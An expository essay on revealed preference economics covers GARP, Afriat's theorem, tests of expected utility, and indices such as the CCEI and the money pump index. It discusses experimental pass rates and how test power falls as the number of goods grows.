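Hal Varian coined the name GARP. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), he showed that an analyst can test a spending record, recover the preferences behind it and forecast new choices without assuming a formula for the utility function. Earlier tests of demand usually needed such a formula, so a failure could mean either that the consumer didn't maximize or that the economist had picked the wrong formula. A GARP violation can't result from picking the wrong formula, because the test doesn't assume one.

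### From no cycles to a utility function

The hard part of the proof is getting from the absence of cycles to the numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a short argument for records in which no bundle costs exactly what the agent spent on a different one.

If such a record satisfies GARP, at least one purchase is not revealed preferred to any other. Otherwise we could move from each purchase to one that it is revealed preferred to, and since the list is finite, we would eventually return to one we had already visited. We can then set that purchase aside, find another like it among the rest, and repeat until only one is left.

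We then put the purchases back in reverse order, assigning each its u and λ as it returns. The first can have u = 0 and λ = 1. When purchase n returns, we choose uₙ low enough that uₙ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xₙ − xᵢ) for every purchase i already in place, then λₙ high enough that uᵢ ≤ uₙ + λₙ pₙ·(xᵢ − xₙ) for each of them. A suitable λₙ always exists because xₙ is not revealed preferred to any xᵢ. Every xᵢ therefore costs more than xₙ at prices pₙ, so pₙ·(xᵢ − xₙ) is positive and a large enough λₙ satisfies the inequality.

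Ties complicate the second choice, since raising λₙ has no effect when the two bundles cost the same. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* handles ties by sorting purchases into levels, according to how long a chain of strictly better purchases is above each, and giving all purchases on a level the same u. GARP guarantees that when the agent bought one bundle on a level, no other bundle on that level cost strictly less, so the inequalities between them hold. Fostel, Scarf and Todd also prove the general case in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (2003).

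Once we have the numbers, we can write down a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

Each purchase defines a plane whose height is uₜ at the bundle the agent bought and rises by λₜ for every extra dollar a bundle would cost at prices pₜ. The utility of a bundle is the height of the lowest plane at that bundle.

To check that the function works, let y be any bundle that the agent could have afforded on occasion t. Since y cost no more than xₜ, plane t has a height of at most uₜ at y, so the lowest plane does too, and U(y) ≤ uₜ. At xₜ, plane t has a height of exactly uₜ, and by the Afriat inequalities every other plane is at least as high, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Therefore no affordable bundle has a higher utility than the one she bought.

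Suppose a shopper buys more of whichever good is cheaper. At prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 6), and at prices (1, 2) she buys (6, 2). She again spends $10 each time, but now each bundle would have cost $14 at the other's prices. Neither is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP holds. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the Afriat inequalities, which both reduce to 0 ≤ 4. The resulting utility function is the smaller of 2x + y − 10 and x + 2y − 10, where x is tea and y is coffee. It equals 0 at both of her bundles, and no bundle she could have afforded either time gives her higher utility.

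This function doesn't fully explain her behavior, because it also equals 0 at (3, 4), which she could have bought for $10 in the first week. Her purchase that week was therefore a best choice, but not the only one. Under other functions, such as xᶜ + yᶜ with c = 1 − log₃ 2 (about 0.37), each of her two purchases is the only best choice. Two purchases aren't enough to determine which function is hers, or whether any of them is.

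Her earlier choices restrict what she can buy next. Krishnamurthy describes the forecast as the set of bundles that would keep the record consistent with GARP. Suppose both drinks now cost $1 and she has $8. Both of her earlier bundles cost exactly $8 at these prices, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. If she buys fewer than two cups of tea, her new bundle would have cost less than the $10 she spent in the first week, so (2, 6) is strictly revealed preferred to it and GARP fails. Buying more than six cups conflicts with (6, 2) in the same way. The forecast is therefore between two and six cups of tea, half the range she can afford. It requires no assumption about the form of her utility function.

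### Why concavity comes free

A utility function is concave if the utility of an average of two bundles is never below the average of their utilities. Roughly, this means that the agent doesn't mind mixtures and that extra units matter less as she gets more. Economists often assume concavity, but on ordinary budgets the assumption adds no empirical content. Afriat's theorem shows that any record that fits some locally nonsatiated ranking also fits a concave utility function, because the function built from the planes is always concave.

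This doesn't mean that people's preferences are concave. Suppose an agent cares only about the larger of her two quantities, so her utility is max(x, y). She prefers both (10, 0) and (0, 10) to their average, (5, 5). On any budget with fixed prices, she spends everything on the cheaper good. An agent with the concave utility x + y does the same, and when the prices are equal she is indifferent among all the ways of spending the money. Whatever the first agent buys is therefore also a best choice for the second, so no record of the first agent's spending can show that her preferences aren't concave.

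We could tell the two agents apart by offering them a menu of only (9, 0) and (5, 5), from which the first takes (9, 0) and the second takes (5, 5). Budgets hide the difference because a shopper who can afford two bundles can also afford every mixture of them. If her true utility function has a dent between two bundles, she never needs to buy a bundle in the dent, and filling it in leaves all her purchases among the best available.

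Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that a version of GARP also applies when prices depend on quantities, as with bulk discounts. Choices satisfy this version exactly when an increasing utility function rationalizes them. As Krishnamurthy notes, that function need not be concave, whereas with fixed prices a concave one can always be found if the choices satisfy GARP.

Even on ordinary budgets, the claim that an agent has a smooth utility function is slightly stronger than the claim that it maximizes, and spending data that satisfy GARP can refute it. If the agent buys the same bundle, with some of every good in it, at two different price ratios, GARP holds, but any utility function that fits must have a kink at that bundle. Someone who wants one left shoe for each right shoe would behave this way.

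### Running the test

A computer can test GARP in three steps. It first calculates what every bundle would have cost at every set of prices, and marks purchase i as directly revealed preferred to purchase j if, at the prices on occasion i, bundle j cost no more than the agent spent. It then uses Warshall's algorithm to fill in the indirect comparisons. For each purchase k in turn, the algorithm marks i over j wherever i is marked over k and k over j. Finally, for every i marked over j, the computer checks whether, at the prices on occasion j, bundle i cost strictly less than the agent spent. GARP holds if it never did.

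The second step matters because each pair of purchases can be consistent even when the full set forms a cycle. Suppose an agent buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and one unit of good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). She spends 2 each time.

| Prices | Cost of one unit of good 1 | Cost of one unit of good 2 | Cost of one unit of good 3 | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
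| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | good 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | good 2 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | good 3 |

Each pair of purchases is consistent when checked alone. Purchase 1 is directly revealed preferred to purchase 2, because good 2 cost only 1 when the agent spent 2 on good 1. Purchase 2 is not directly revealed preferred to purchase 1, because good 1 cost 3 on the second occasion, when the agent spent 2. The same pattern holds for purchases 2 and 3, and for purchases 3 and 1. Warshall's algorithm then finds the chain from purchase 1 through purchase 2 to purchase 3, and marks purchase 1 as revealed preferred to purchase 3. But purchase 3 is strictly directly revealed preferred to purchase 1, because good 1 cost only 1 on the third occasion, when the agent spent 2, so the purchases violate GARP.

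If a record of purchases with two goods violates GARP, some pair of those purchases already conflicts, a result that goes back to Hugh Rose in 1958. Crawford and Tian (2026) explain in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that longer cycles matter only with three or more goods. A tester who offers two goods can therefore find every violation by comparing purchases two at a time, but she cannot observe a cycle that contains no conflicting pair.

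The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so 50 purchases take only about 125,000 elementary steps. A tester can also look for the Afriat numbers directly with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For 50 purchases, the program has about 2,500 inequalities and 100 unknowns. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* describes a third method, which computes the numbers with a shortest-path algorithm like those that find routes through a road network.

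These methods also apply when the agent is not a person and the prices are not money. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem to test whether a radar is maximizing something. The radar divides its time among several targets, and the "price" of each target is the precision with which the radar already expects to track it. An observer who controls the targets can maneuver them to change these prices, record how the radar reallocates its time, and check the record for cycles. The test requires that the radar face a real constraint and that the observer know what it is. If the observer is wrong about the constraint, a violation may only mean that the radar was solving a different problem.

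### Goods that come in whole units

Afriat's theorem assumes that the agent can buy any quantity of a good, including fractions of a unit. If she can buy only whole units, a maximizer can violate GARP. Suppose good 1 costs 3 and good 2 costs 2. An agent with 3 to spend buys one unit of good 1. Later the prices are reversed, and with 3 to spend she buys one unit of good 2. Each time she could have bought the other good for less, so GARP fails. Yet a utility function that counts units rationalizes both purchases. She can't afford two units of anything, so one unit of either good is the best she can do, and the 1 she would save by choosing the cheaper good wouldn't buy anything.

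The exception disappears if the agent can use leftover money. Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 that if she can also buy some divisible good, her spending on the whole-unit goods satisfies GARP, even if nobody records her purchases of the divisible one. An experimenter can provide such a good by letting subjects keep their change.

Some violations can't be explained by goods being sold only in whole units. In the three-good cycle above, the agent spent 2 on one unit each time, when the same 2 would have bought two units of another good. If she always wants more, one unit of good 1 is at least as good as two of good 2, and so better than one of good 2. By the same reasoning, one unit of good 2 is better than one of good 3, which is better than one of good 1, so the cycle remains.

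### Expected utility on budgets

Passing GARP shows only that some increasing utility function fits the agent's choices. When she faces risk, economists usually want to know whether she maximizes expected utility, which is a stronger claim. They test this with goods whose payments depend on which state occurs. A claim on state 1 pays $1 if state 1 occurs and nothing otherwise, and a bundle such as (4, 2) pays $4 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. The subject buys claims with a budget of points. If she maximizes expected utility, the utility of a bundle (x₁, x₂) is μ₁u(x₁) + μ₂u(x₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of the states and u is her utility for money.

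If everyone knows the probabilities, a single purchase can show that a subject does not maximize expected utility, whereas a violation of GARP takes at least two. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and at prices (2, 1) the subject spends 10 points on (4, 2). The bundle (2, 4) gives her the same gamble, an even chance of $4 or $2, for 8 points, leaving 2 points to buy more claims. No expected utility maximizer who wants more money would buy (4, 2).

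If she has to judge the probabilities herself, the same purchase is reasonable, because she may think state 1 is more likely. Now suppose that at prices (1, 2) she has 20 points and buys (4, 8). GARP holds. The second bundle is revealed preferred to the first, but the first is not revealed preferred to the second, which would have cost 16 points on the first occasion, when she spent 10. Expected utility still fails, because no single set of beliefs can explain both purchases. She could have saved 2 points by swapping the two payments in the first bundle, so she must think state 1 is more likely than state 2. She could have saved 4 points by swapping them in the second, so she must think state 2 is more likely.

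Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition for an agent whose beliefs are unknown and who is risk-averse, meaning that u is concave. Their Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU), published in 2015, applies to lists of pairs of payments taken from anywhere in the record. Each pair consists of a larger and a smaller payment, and each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones. The price ratio for a pair is the price of the claim behind the larger payment divided by the price of the claim behind the smaller one. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every such list.

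The condition follows from how a maximizer divides her budget. If u is smooth and she buys some of every claim, then μₛu′(xₜₛ) = λₜpₜₛ for each state s and purchase t. Here μₛ is her belief about state s, xₜₛ is the payment, pₜₛ is its price, u′ is the extra utility from another dollar, and λₜ is the extra utility from a larger budget. When we multiply the price ratios, the beliefs and the λs cancel because each state and each purchase appears as often in the numerators as in the denominators. This leaves a product of terms that each divide u′ at a larger payment by u′ at a smaller one. For a risk-averse agent, none of these terms is above 1, so their product isn't either.

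In the example, one pair is the $4 and $2 payments from the first purchase, and the other is the $8 and $4 payments from the second. Each state accounts for one larger and one smaller payment, and so does each purchase. Both price ratios are 2, so their product is 4 and the data violate SARSEU. Echenique and Saito showed that a linear program can check SARSEU, so a tester doesn't have to try every possible list. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes applying the program to language models' choices and reports that no one appears to have run such a test on them.

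Assuming risk aversion rules out additional choices here, whereas assuming concavity in Afriat's theorem did not. Suppose state 1 has a known probability of 60% and state 2 of 40%, a claim to $1 in state 1 costs 1.25 points and a claim to $1 in state 2 costs 1, and the subject spends all 10 points on state 2. She gets a 40% chance of $10 when she could have had a 60% chance of $8. No risk-averse expected utility maximizer does this, but one with u(x) = x² does, because 0.4 × 100 is more than 0.6 × 64. Echenique therefore warns that a subject who fails a test that assumes risk aversion may be an expected utility maximizer who likes risk.

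Polisson, Quah and Ludovic Renou removed the assumption. They proved that the tester needs to consider only bundles made up of zero and the payments that already appear in the record. If some increasing u makes each purchase the best of these bundles that the agent could afford, then some utility function defined on all amounts of money makes each purchase the best in its full budget. The risk-lover's record contains only the amounts 0 and 10, and the only affordable bundles made from them are (0, 0) and (0, 10), so she passes.

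The same approach applies to payments on different dates, with a discount factor in place of the probabilities. An agent who discounts the future at a constant rate never values a later dollar above an earlier one. If she also prefers smooth consumption, she buys more of the later payment than of the earlier one only when the later one is cheaper. A single purchase that breaks this rule refutes the claim that she has these preferences. Buying more of the earlier payment does not refute the claim by itself, because she may be impatient.

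Some violations of expected utility look like a reasonable dislike of unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) recasts Daniel Ellsberg's paradox as budget choices with three states. Subjects know that state 2 has a probability of one third and that states 1 and 3 share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. In an example with numbers that fit the paper's pattern, a subject buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1).

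She spends 11 points each time, and each bundle would have cost 13 at the prices of the other purchase, so her choices satisfy GARP. But in the first purchase she holds more of state 2 than of state 1, although state 2's claim costs twice as much. That makes sense only if she thinks state 1 has a probability below one third. The second purchase implies the same about state 3. States 1 and 3 would then have a combined probability below two thirds, which contradicts what she knows. A model in which she judges each bundle by the least favorable probabilities she considers possible can explain both purchases.

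Dembo and colleagues ran a series of increasingly strict tests on 154 people, each of whom had made many choices from three-state budgets. Twenty of them (13%) passed GARP exactly, and the other 134 therefore could not pass any of the stricter tests. Only one of the 20 passed the next test, which also required her to prefer better gambles, given the known odds, and to treat states 1 and 3 alike. No one passed when the test treated all three states as equally likely, so no one passed the test of expected utility, which adds a further requirement. Allowing unequal beliefs made little difference. Passing exactly is a severe standard for so many choices, and the study also scores near misses with a version of the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how much of the budget the inconsistencies waste.

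## How bad a violation is, and how easily random choice would pass

Most people who choose from many budgets violate GARP at least once, as the great majority of Dembo and colleagues' subjects did. A pass-or-fail test treats someone who violated GARP once, by a few cents, the same as someone who chose at random. Economists therefore measure how large the violations are. They also calculate how often an agent choosing at random would pass, because a pass means little if almost any set of choices would pass.

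### The critical cost efficiency index

In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring a violation by how much of each budget an analyst has to ignore to make it disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase xₜ counts as revealed preferred to another bundle y only if pₜ·y ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ), meaning that y would have cost at most a share e of what the agent spent. With e = 1 this is the ordinary comparison. With e = 0.9, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that were at least 10% cheaper. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP, or strictly the supremum, since GARP may fail at the index itself. GARP holds at every smaller e, so a computer can find the index by binary search, testing GARP at each step.

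The shopper who bought (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) spent $10 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $8. When e is above 0.8, each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. At e = 0.8 the comparisons become ties and GARP holds, so her CCEI is 0.8. The agent who bought one unit of each of three goods, one good at a time, spent 2 each time, and the next bundle in the cycle would have cost 1, so her CCEI is 0.5.

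Removing any one comparison breaks a cycle, so the index depends only on the comparison in which the bundle the agent passed over cost the largest share of what she spent. If that share was 80% on one occasion and 50% on the other, the CCEI is 0.8, the same as if both had been 80%. If a record contains several cycles, the index is the lowest of their values. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes Varian's variant as letting the adjustment differ from one purchase to the next.

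A CCEI of 0.8 means that an agent could have saved about 20% of her spending in her worst round, under the increasing utility function most favorable to her. Polisson and Quah (2024) make this precise in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. For some increasing utility function, she could not have saved materially more than 20% in any round and still been as well off as with the bundle she bought. For every increasing utility function, she could have saved 20%, or as close to it as we like, in at least one round. Researchers often describe such an agent as wasting 20% of her income, but the figure does not apply to her spending as a whole.

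Even a CCEI of 1 doesn't mean she spent as little as possible. Suppose she buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), for a total of 10. If she had bought the larger bundle at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices, she would have spent 8. Polisson and Quah count her as fully efficient because she may have had a reason to want more in the second period, such as a holiday.

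### How much money a trader could take

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures a violation by the profit a trader could make from it. A trader who knew the shopper's habits could buy (2, 4) for $8 at the first week's prices and sell it to her for $10 at the second week's. He could also buy (4, 2) for $8 at the second week's prices and sell it to her for $10 at the first week's. The money pump index is his $4 profit divided by the $20 she spends, or 0.2.

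For any cycle x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the money pump index is the sum of pₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) divided by the sum of pₜ·xₜ, where xₙ₊₁ = x₁. For the three-good cycle this is (1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 0.5. In both examples the index equals 1 minus the CCEI, but only because every link loses the same share of the same budget. When the links differ, the money pump index adds up all the losses, while the CCEI depends on the smallest one.

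Echenique and colleagues treat the trader as fictional and take no position on whether real traders exploit inconsistent shoppers. A theorem in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) nonetheless connects the amount this trader can pump from a consumer with how far the consumer falls short of maximizing a utility function.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in an American city. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once in 26 observations, but the violations were small, centered on 6% of food spending, or about $12.80 a month. Shelf prices can differ from what people pay at the till, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that errors in the recorded prices produced violations of this size. This failure to reject is weak evidence that the households were maximizing, because the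 statistical test rejects less often than it should.

The money pump index describes one cycle, and a record of 26 observations can contain about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment on the paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that the mean and median of the index over all of a household's cycles are computationally hard to find. They proposed using the maximum and minimum instead, which can be computed quickly. The "money pump index" reported for a household can therefore be a different statistic in different studies.

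### How many choices have to go

In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. Maks proposed finding the largest consistent set of an agent's choices. Their index is the share of all the choices that belong to this set, and it also works for menus without prices. Suppose a guest takes tea from {tea, coffee, juice, water}, coffee from {coffee, juice, water} and juice from {juice, water}. She is then offered all four again and takes water. Every pair of drinks is now part of a cycle, so an index that counts conflicting pairs gives her the worst possible score. But the first three choices fit a ranking, so the Houtman–Maks index is 3 out of 4. Dean (2015) uses a similar case in *Testing for Rationality* to argue that this index copes better with a single slip. Finding the largest consistent set is hard for long records, although standard optimization software handles many practical cases.

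The Houtman–Maks index doesn't depend on how much a violation costs. In another of Dean's examples, two buyers each have $10 on two occasions. At prices (2, 2), one buys (1, 4) and the other buys (2, 3). At prices (3, 1), both buy (3, 1), although the first buyer's earlier bundle would have cost $7 and the second buyer's $9. The index is the same for both because an analyst has to drop one of the two purchases from each record. The other two indices reflect the fact that the first buyer's mistake was more expensive.

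| Record | CCEI | Largest consistent set | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper's (4, 2) and (2, 4) | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0.2 |
| Three-good cycle | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| Buyer of (1, 4) and (3, 1) | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |
| Buyer of (2, 3) and (3, 1) | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1) at prices (1, 1), then (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.17 |

### When a violation scores a perfect 1

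The last row of the table is a record that violates GARP and still has a CCEI of 1. When the agent bought (1, 1) for 2, the bundle (2, 0) would also have cost 2, so (1, 1) is revealed preferred to (2, 0). When she bought (2, 0) for 4, the bundle (1, 1) would have cost only 3, so GARP fails. But for any e below 1, the first comparison disappears, because 2 is more than 2e. GARP therefore holds at every e below 1, and the CCEI is 1.

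Such a violation can be expensive. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the comparisons are exact ties. In one version, the agent spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and on the last occasion she could have bought her first bundle for 0.01. The CCEI is 1, while the money pump index is 0.99/1.2, or about 0.83. With other numbers, the money pump index can be as close to 1 as we like.

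The CCEI changes smoothly as choices change, whereas the money pump index can jump when a choice barely changes. If the agent in the table had bought (2.01, 0) instead of (2, 0), the tie would have disappeared and her choices would have satisfied GARP. Her CCEI would have stayed at 1, but her money pump index would have dropped from 0.17 to 0. Andrews, who wants an index that can serve as a penalty in training language models, regards such jumps as a drawback. However, the money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, while the CCEI can be 1 despite a violation that involves a tie.

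A tester can avoid the problem by drawing the budgets suitably. Andrews proves that, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds, provided that:

- the tester draws each round's prices independently from a continuous distribution;
- income is fixed, or drawn independently of the prices;
- the agent spends the whole budget;
- the agent's choice in each round depends only on that round's prices and income.

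The proof uses the fact that ties have probability zero. A tie occurs when bundle xₛ costs exactly what the agent spent in round t. This requires the prices in round t to lie on a particular plane, and a continuous draw lands on a given plane with probability zero. Without ties, every comparison in a cycle is strict, so even the highest cost ratio in the cycle is below 1. The cycle remains at every e above that ratio, so the CCEI must be below 1.

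Common designs break these conditions. Small whole-number prices often produce ties, as the example shows, and an agent that remembers earlier rounds may let them affect its choice. The tester can address this by reporting the GARP result alongside the CCEI, which takes no extra work because the program that computes the CCEI already tests GARP.

### Whether the index measures degrees of rationality

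Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI, and objects to the way many of them interpret it. One objection is to calling 1 − CCEI the share of a budget that an agent wasted, because she could have saved other amounts and nothing singles out this one as the waste. Suppose she buys (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), spending 1 each time. At the other occasion's prices, the bundles would have cost 0.8 and 0.5, so the CCEI is 0.8. She would have saved 0.2 by buying both bundles at the second prices, but 0.7, or 35% of her total spending, by buying each bundle at the other's prices. That 35% is also her money pump index.

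He also objects to ranking people by the index. Suppose a person switches between two sets of tastes. Under the first, they always spend 10% of the budget on good 1 and 90% on good 2, and under the second they do the reverse. Alice follows the first set in nine rounds out of ten, while Bob alternates. With a budget of 1 and prices that switch between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one round of the other tastes is enough to create the worst cycle. Bob's other switches don't lower his score further. The Houtman–Maks index separates them, since an analyst has to drop one of Alice's ten choices and five of Bob's to make the rest consistent.

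In another example, the CCEI ranks two people the wrong way round. There are four goods, with prices (2, 3, 1, 1) in one round and (1, 1, 2, 3) in the next. Both people spend almost all their money on the first two goods in the first round and on the last two in the second. The first person splits the money 60–40 both times, and the second splits it 90–10. Echenique measures how unstable each person's tastes are by the distance between their budget shares in the two rounds, which is about 1.02 for the first person and 1.28 for the second. Yet the second person has the higher CCEI, 0.48 against 0.43. This example is less convincing than the one with Alice and Bob because it depends on that distance measure, which Echenique concedes is arbitrary, though reasonable.

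If the CCEI can rank people in the wrong order, the size of a difference between two scores is even harder to interpret. Echenique warns that a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 0.8 to 0.85, but linear regressions that use the index treat the two as equal.

Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the CCEI, and there is none when it is used as a measure of cost efficiency. Dziewulski (2020) also gives it a psychological meaning, showing that it is equivalent to a just-noticeable difference, which is how unlike two options must be before the agent can tell them apart. Neither interpretation makes Bob as consistent as Alice, though. The CCEI is a sound measure of how costly the worst inconsistency was, but studies of how often an agent is inconsistent should also report the Houtman–Maks index.

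### How people score

Human scores are most instructive when they are reported alongside the scores of random choosers. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave 31 second-graders, 42 sixth-graders and 55 economics undergraduates 11 lists of bundles made up of bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice. Each list had three to seven bundles on a budget line, so the children didn't have to do any arithmetic. The participants had 30 seconds per list and later chances to change their minds, and they took home the bundle they had chosen from one list. The researchers also simulated choosers, some picking uniformly at random and others picking each bundle with the same frequency as the participants had.

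| Group | Average number of the 11 choices in a violation | Average CCEI | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth-graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random, uniform | 8.9 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Random, at participants' frequencies | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Three quarters of the second-graders violated GARP, even though the average CCEI was a seemingly high 0.93. Children's choices became more consistent between the ages of 7 and 11 and changed little after that. Sixth-graders with higher mathematics scores were not significantly more consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a child who passes this test might fail a harder one, so the pass rates don't show how many children can choose rationally.

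The experimenters had first planned to use economics graduate students and faculty as the adult standard. Those participants knew the theory and cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about the chips and juice. Most of them chose bundles at the ends of the budget lines, which they knew would satisfy GARP, so their consistency didn't show how well they pursued what they liked.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) is the standard study of adults in general. It covered 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would pay out one account, with equal chances for each. The computer drew a new budget line each round. The most a participant could put in either account was never above 100 points, and for at least one account it was 50 or more.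 Participants were paid for one round, at €0.25 a point.

People were more consistent if they were younger, had higher incomes or had more education. Among the people mainly responsible for their household's finances, Choi and colleagues found that a CCEI one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even after allowing for income, education and occupation. They take this as evidence that the test measures an ability that matters outside the laboratory. The result is a correlation, and it treats the CCEI as a scale with equal steps, which Echenique warns against. Still, the scores probably would not predict wealth if they were only noise.

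Other experiments have produced very different pass rates, according to Harbaugh and colleagues. James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money with another person under eight budgets, and 9% violated GARP. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets over eight goods, and 57% violated it. The pass rates alone don't show whether the students who shared money had clearer preferences or an easier test.

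### A chooser with no preferences

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing subjects with simulated agents that choose a point on each budget line at random. The power of a test is the share of these agents that violate GARP. The shopper's two budget lines cross at (3⅓, 3⅓). A bundle from the first line would have been affordable in the second week only if it lies on the third of the line with the most tea, and a bundle from the second line would have been affordable in the first week only if it lies on the third with the most coffee. A violation requires both, so the test's power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and random choosers pass 89% of the time.

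By the same calculation, random choice is less likely to pass when the agent faces each budget more than once. If it faces each budget twice, a violation requires at least one of its two choices on each line to land in the bad third, which has probability (1 − (2/3)²)², or about 31%. If it faces each budget ten times, about 97% of random choosers fail.

A weak test also makes a high CCEI easy to get. On the shopper's two budgets, the CCEI can't fall below 0.5, and random choosers average 0.98. Some researchers count subjects as close enough to maximizing if their CCEI is at least 0.95, and 91% of random choosers reach that threshold on these budgets. On Harbaugh's 11 lists, uniform random choosers averaged 0.65, so 0.95 is a much better score there.

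Reinhard Selten gave a more general version of this idea in 1991. A theory's area is the share of possible outcomes that it allows. For the shopper's budgets, the area of GARP is 8/9, which is also the pass rate of the uniform random chooser. For single choices from every menu that can be made from three drinks, the theory that choices follow a strict ranking has an area of 25%.

Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure, predictive success, to consumer choice in 2011. It is the pass rate minus the area, so it runs from −1 to 1. If every subject passes a test that nobody could fail, it is 0. If 60% of subjects pass a test with an area of 0.9, it is −0.3, because subjects pass less often than random choosers would. Of the knitters who chose among four dresses, 70.4% fit a ranking, while a random chooser fits one about 0.1% of the time, so predictive success is 0.70. For Harbaugh's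 participants, using the 2% pass rate of the second kind of random chooser as the area, it is 0.24 at age 7, 0.60 at 11 and 0.63 at 21.

The result depends on the kind of random chooser. Uniform choosers are the usual comparison because they require no theory of how people behave, but hardly anyone chooses uniformly along a budget line. People's choices tend to cluster, for example around even splits. In Harbaugh's study, random choosers that copied the participants' choice frequencies scored 0.75, noticeably closer to the children's scores than the uniform choosers' 0.65. A test can also have high power against random choice but little power against another alternative, such as a rule of thumb that happens to satisfy GARP.

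### Why more goods make the test weaker

One might expect people to violate GARP more often when they have more goods to weigh against one another. That may be true of people, but Crawford and Tian show that the test itself becomes easier to pass. In their example with two goods and two budgets, the area is 40/49, or about 0.82. When they add a third good, it rises to about 0.95. They prove that for any fixed number of purchases, the area tends to 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods K grows:

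area ≥ 1 − C·exp(−cK)

Here C depends only on the number of purchases, and c depends on how the prices vary. The result assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that relative prices keep varying as goods are added. It doesn't guarantee that every additional good raises the area.

Cycles become rare when the shopper has more drinks to choose from. Suppose half of the drinks cost $2 in the first week and $1 in the second, and the other half do the reverse. She could have afforded one week's bundle in the other week only if she spent at least two thirds of her money on the drinks that were expensive when she bought them. With two drinks, a random chooser spends that much a third of the time. With many drinks, a random division of the budget nearly always puts about half the money in each group, much as a long run of coin flips nearly always gives about half heads.

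| Number of drinks | Chance that one week's bundle was affordable in the other week | Random choosers who violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.4% |

The general proof works the same way. For each good, we take the ratio of its price on one occasion to its price on the next, with prices measured relative to income. Around a cycle these ratios multiply to 1, because the price ends where it began. If relative prices vary, the averages of these ratios over goods multiply to more than 1, so at least one link has an average above 1. On that link, a bundle with evenly spread spending would have cost more than the agent's budget on the other occasion. The cycle can therefore exist only if she concentrated her spending on goods that were cheap on that other occasion, which a random chooser almost never does when there are many goods. This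 holds for cycles of any length.

The loss is large at realistic numbers of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian simulated prices that vary as much as those 2,100 Denver households paid for groceries between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, the area is above 0.9 by nine goods and above 0.95 by eleven. Doubling the purchases to 20 only raises those thresholds to 13 and 15 goods, and even with 50 purchases the area reaches 0.95 by 20 goods.

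Testers can recover some power by testing the stronger claim that the agent maximizes and has separable preferences. Separability means that her ranking of the goods in one group, such as drinks, doesn't depend on what she buys from the other groups. Her purchases must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten purchases, the area is 0.9996 without separability, 0.73 if the goods form three groups of eight, and 0.07 if they form six groups of four. The last two figures are upper bounds, because Crawford and Tian checked only conditions that separability implies. If the groups' utilities also add up, the area is 0.66 for three groups and 0.005 for six. But an agent that fails the stricter test may still be a maximizer whose preferences aren't separable.

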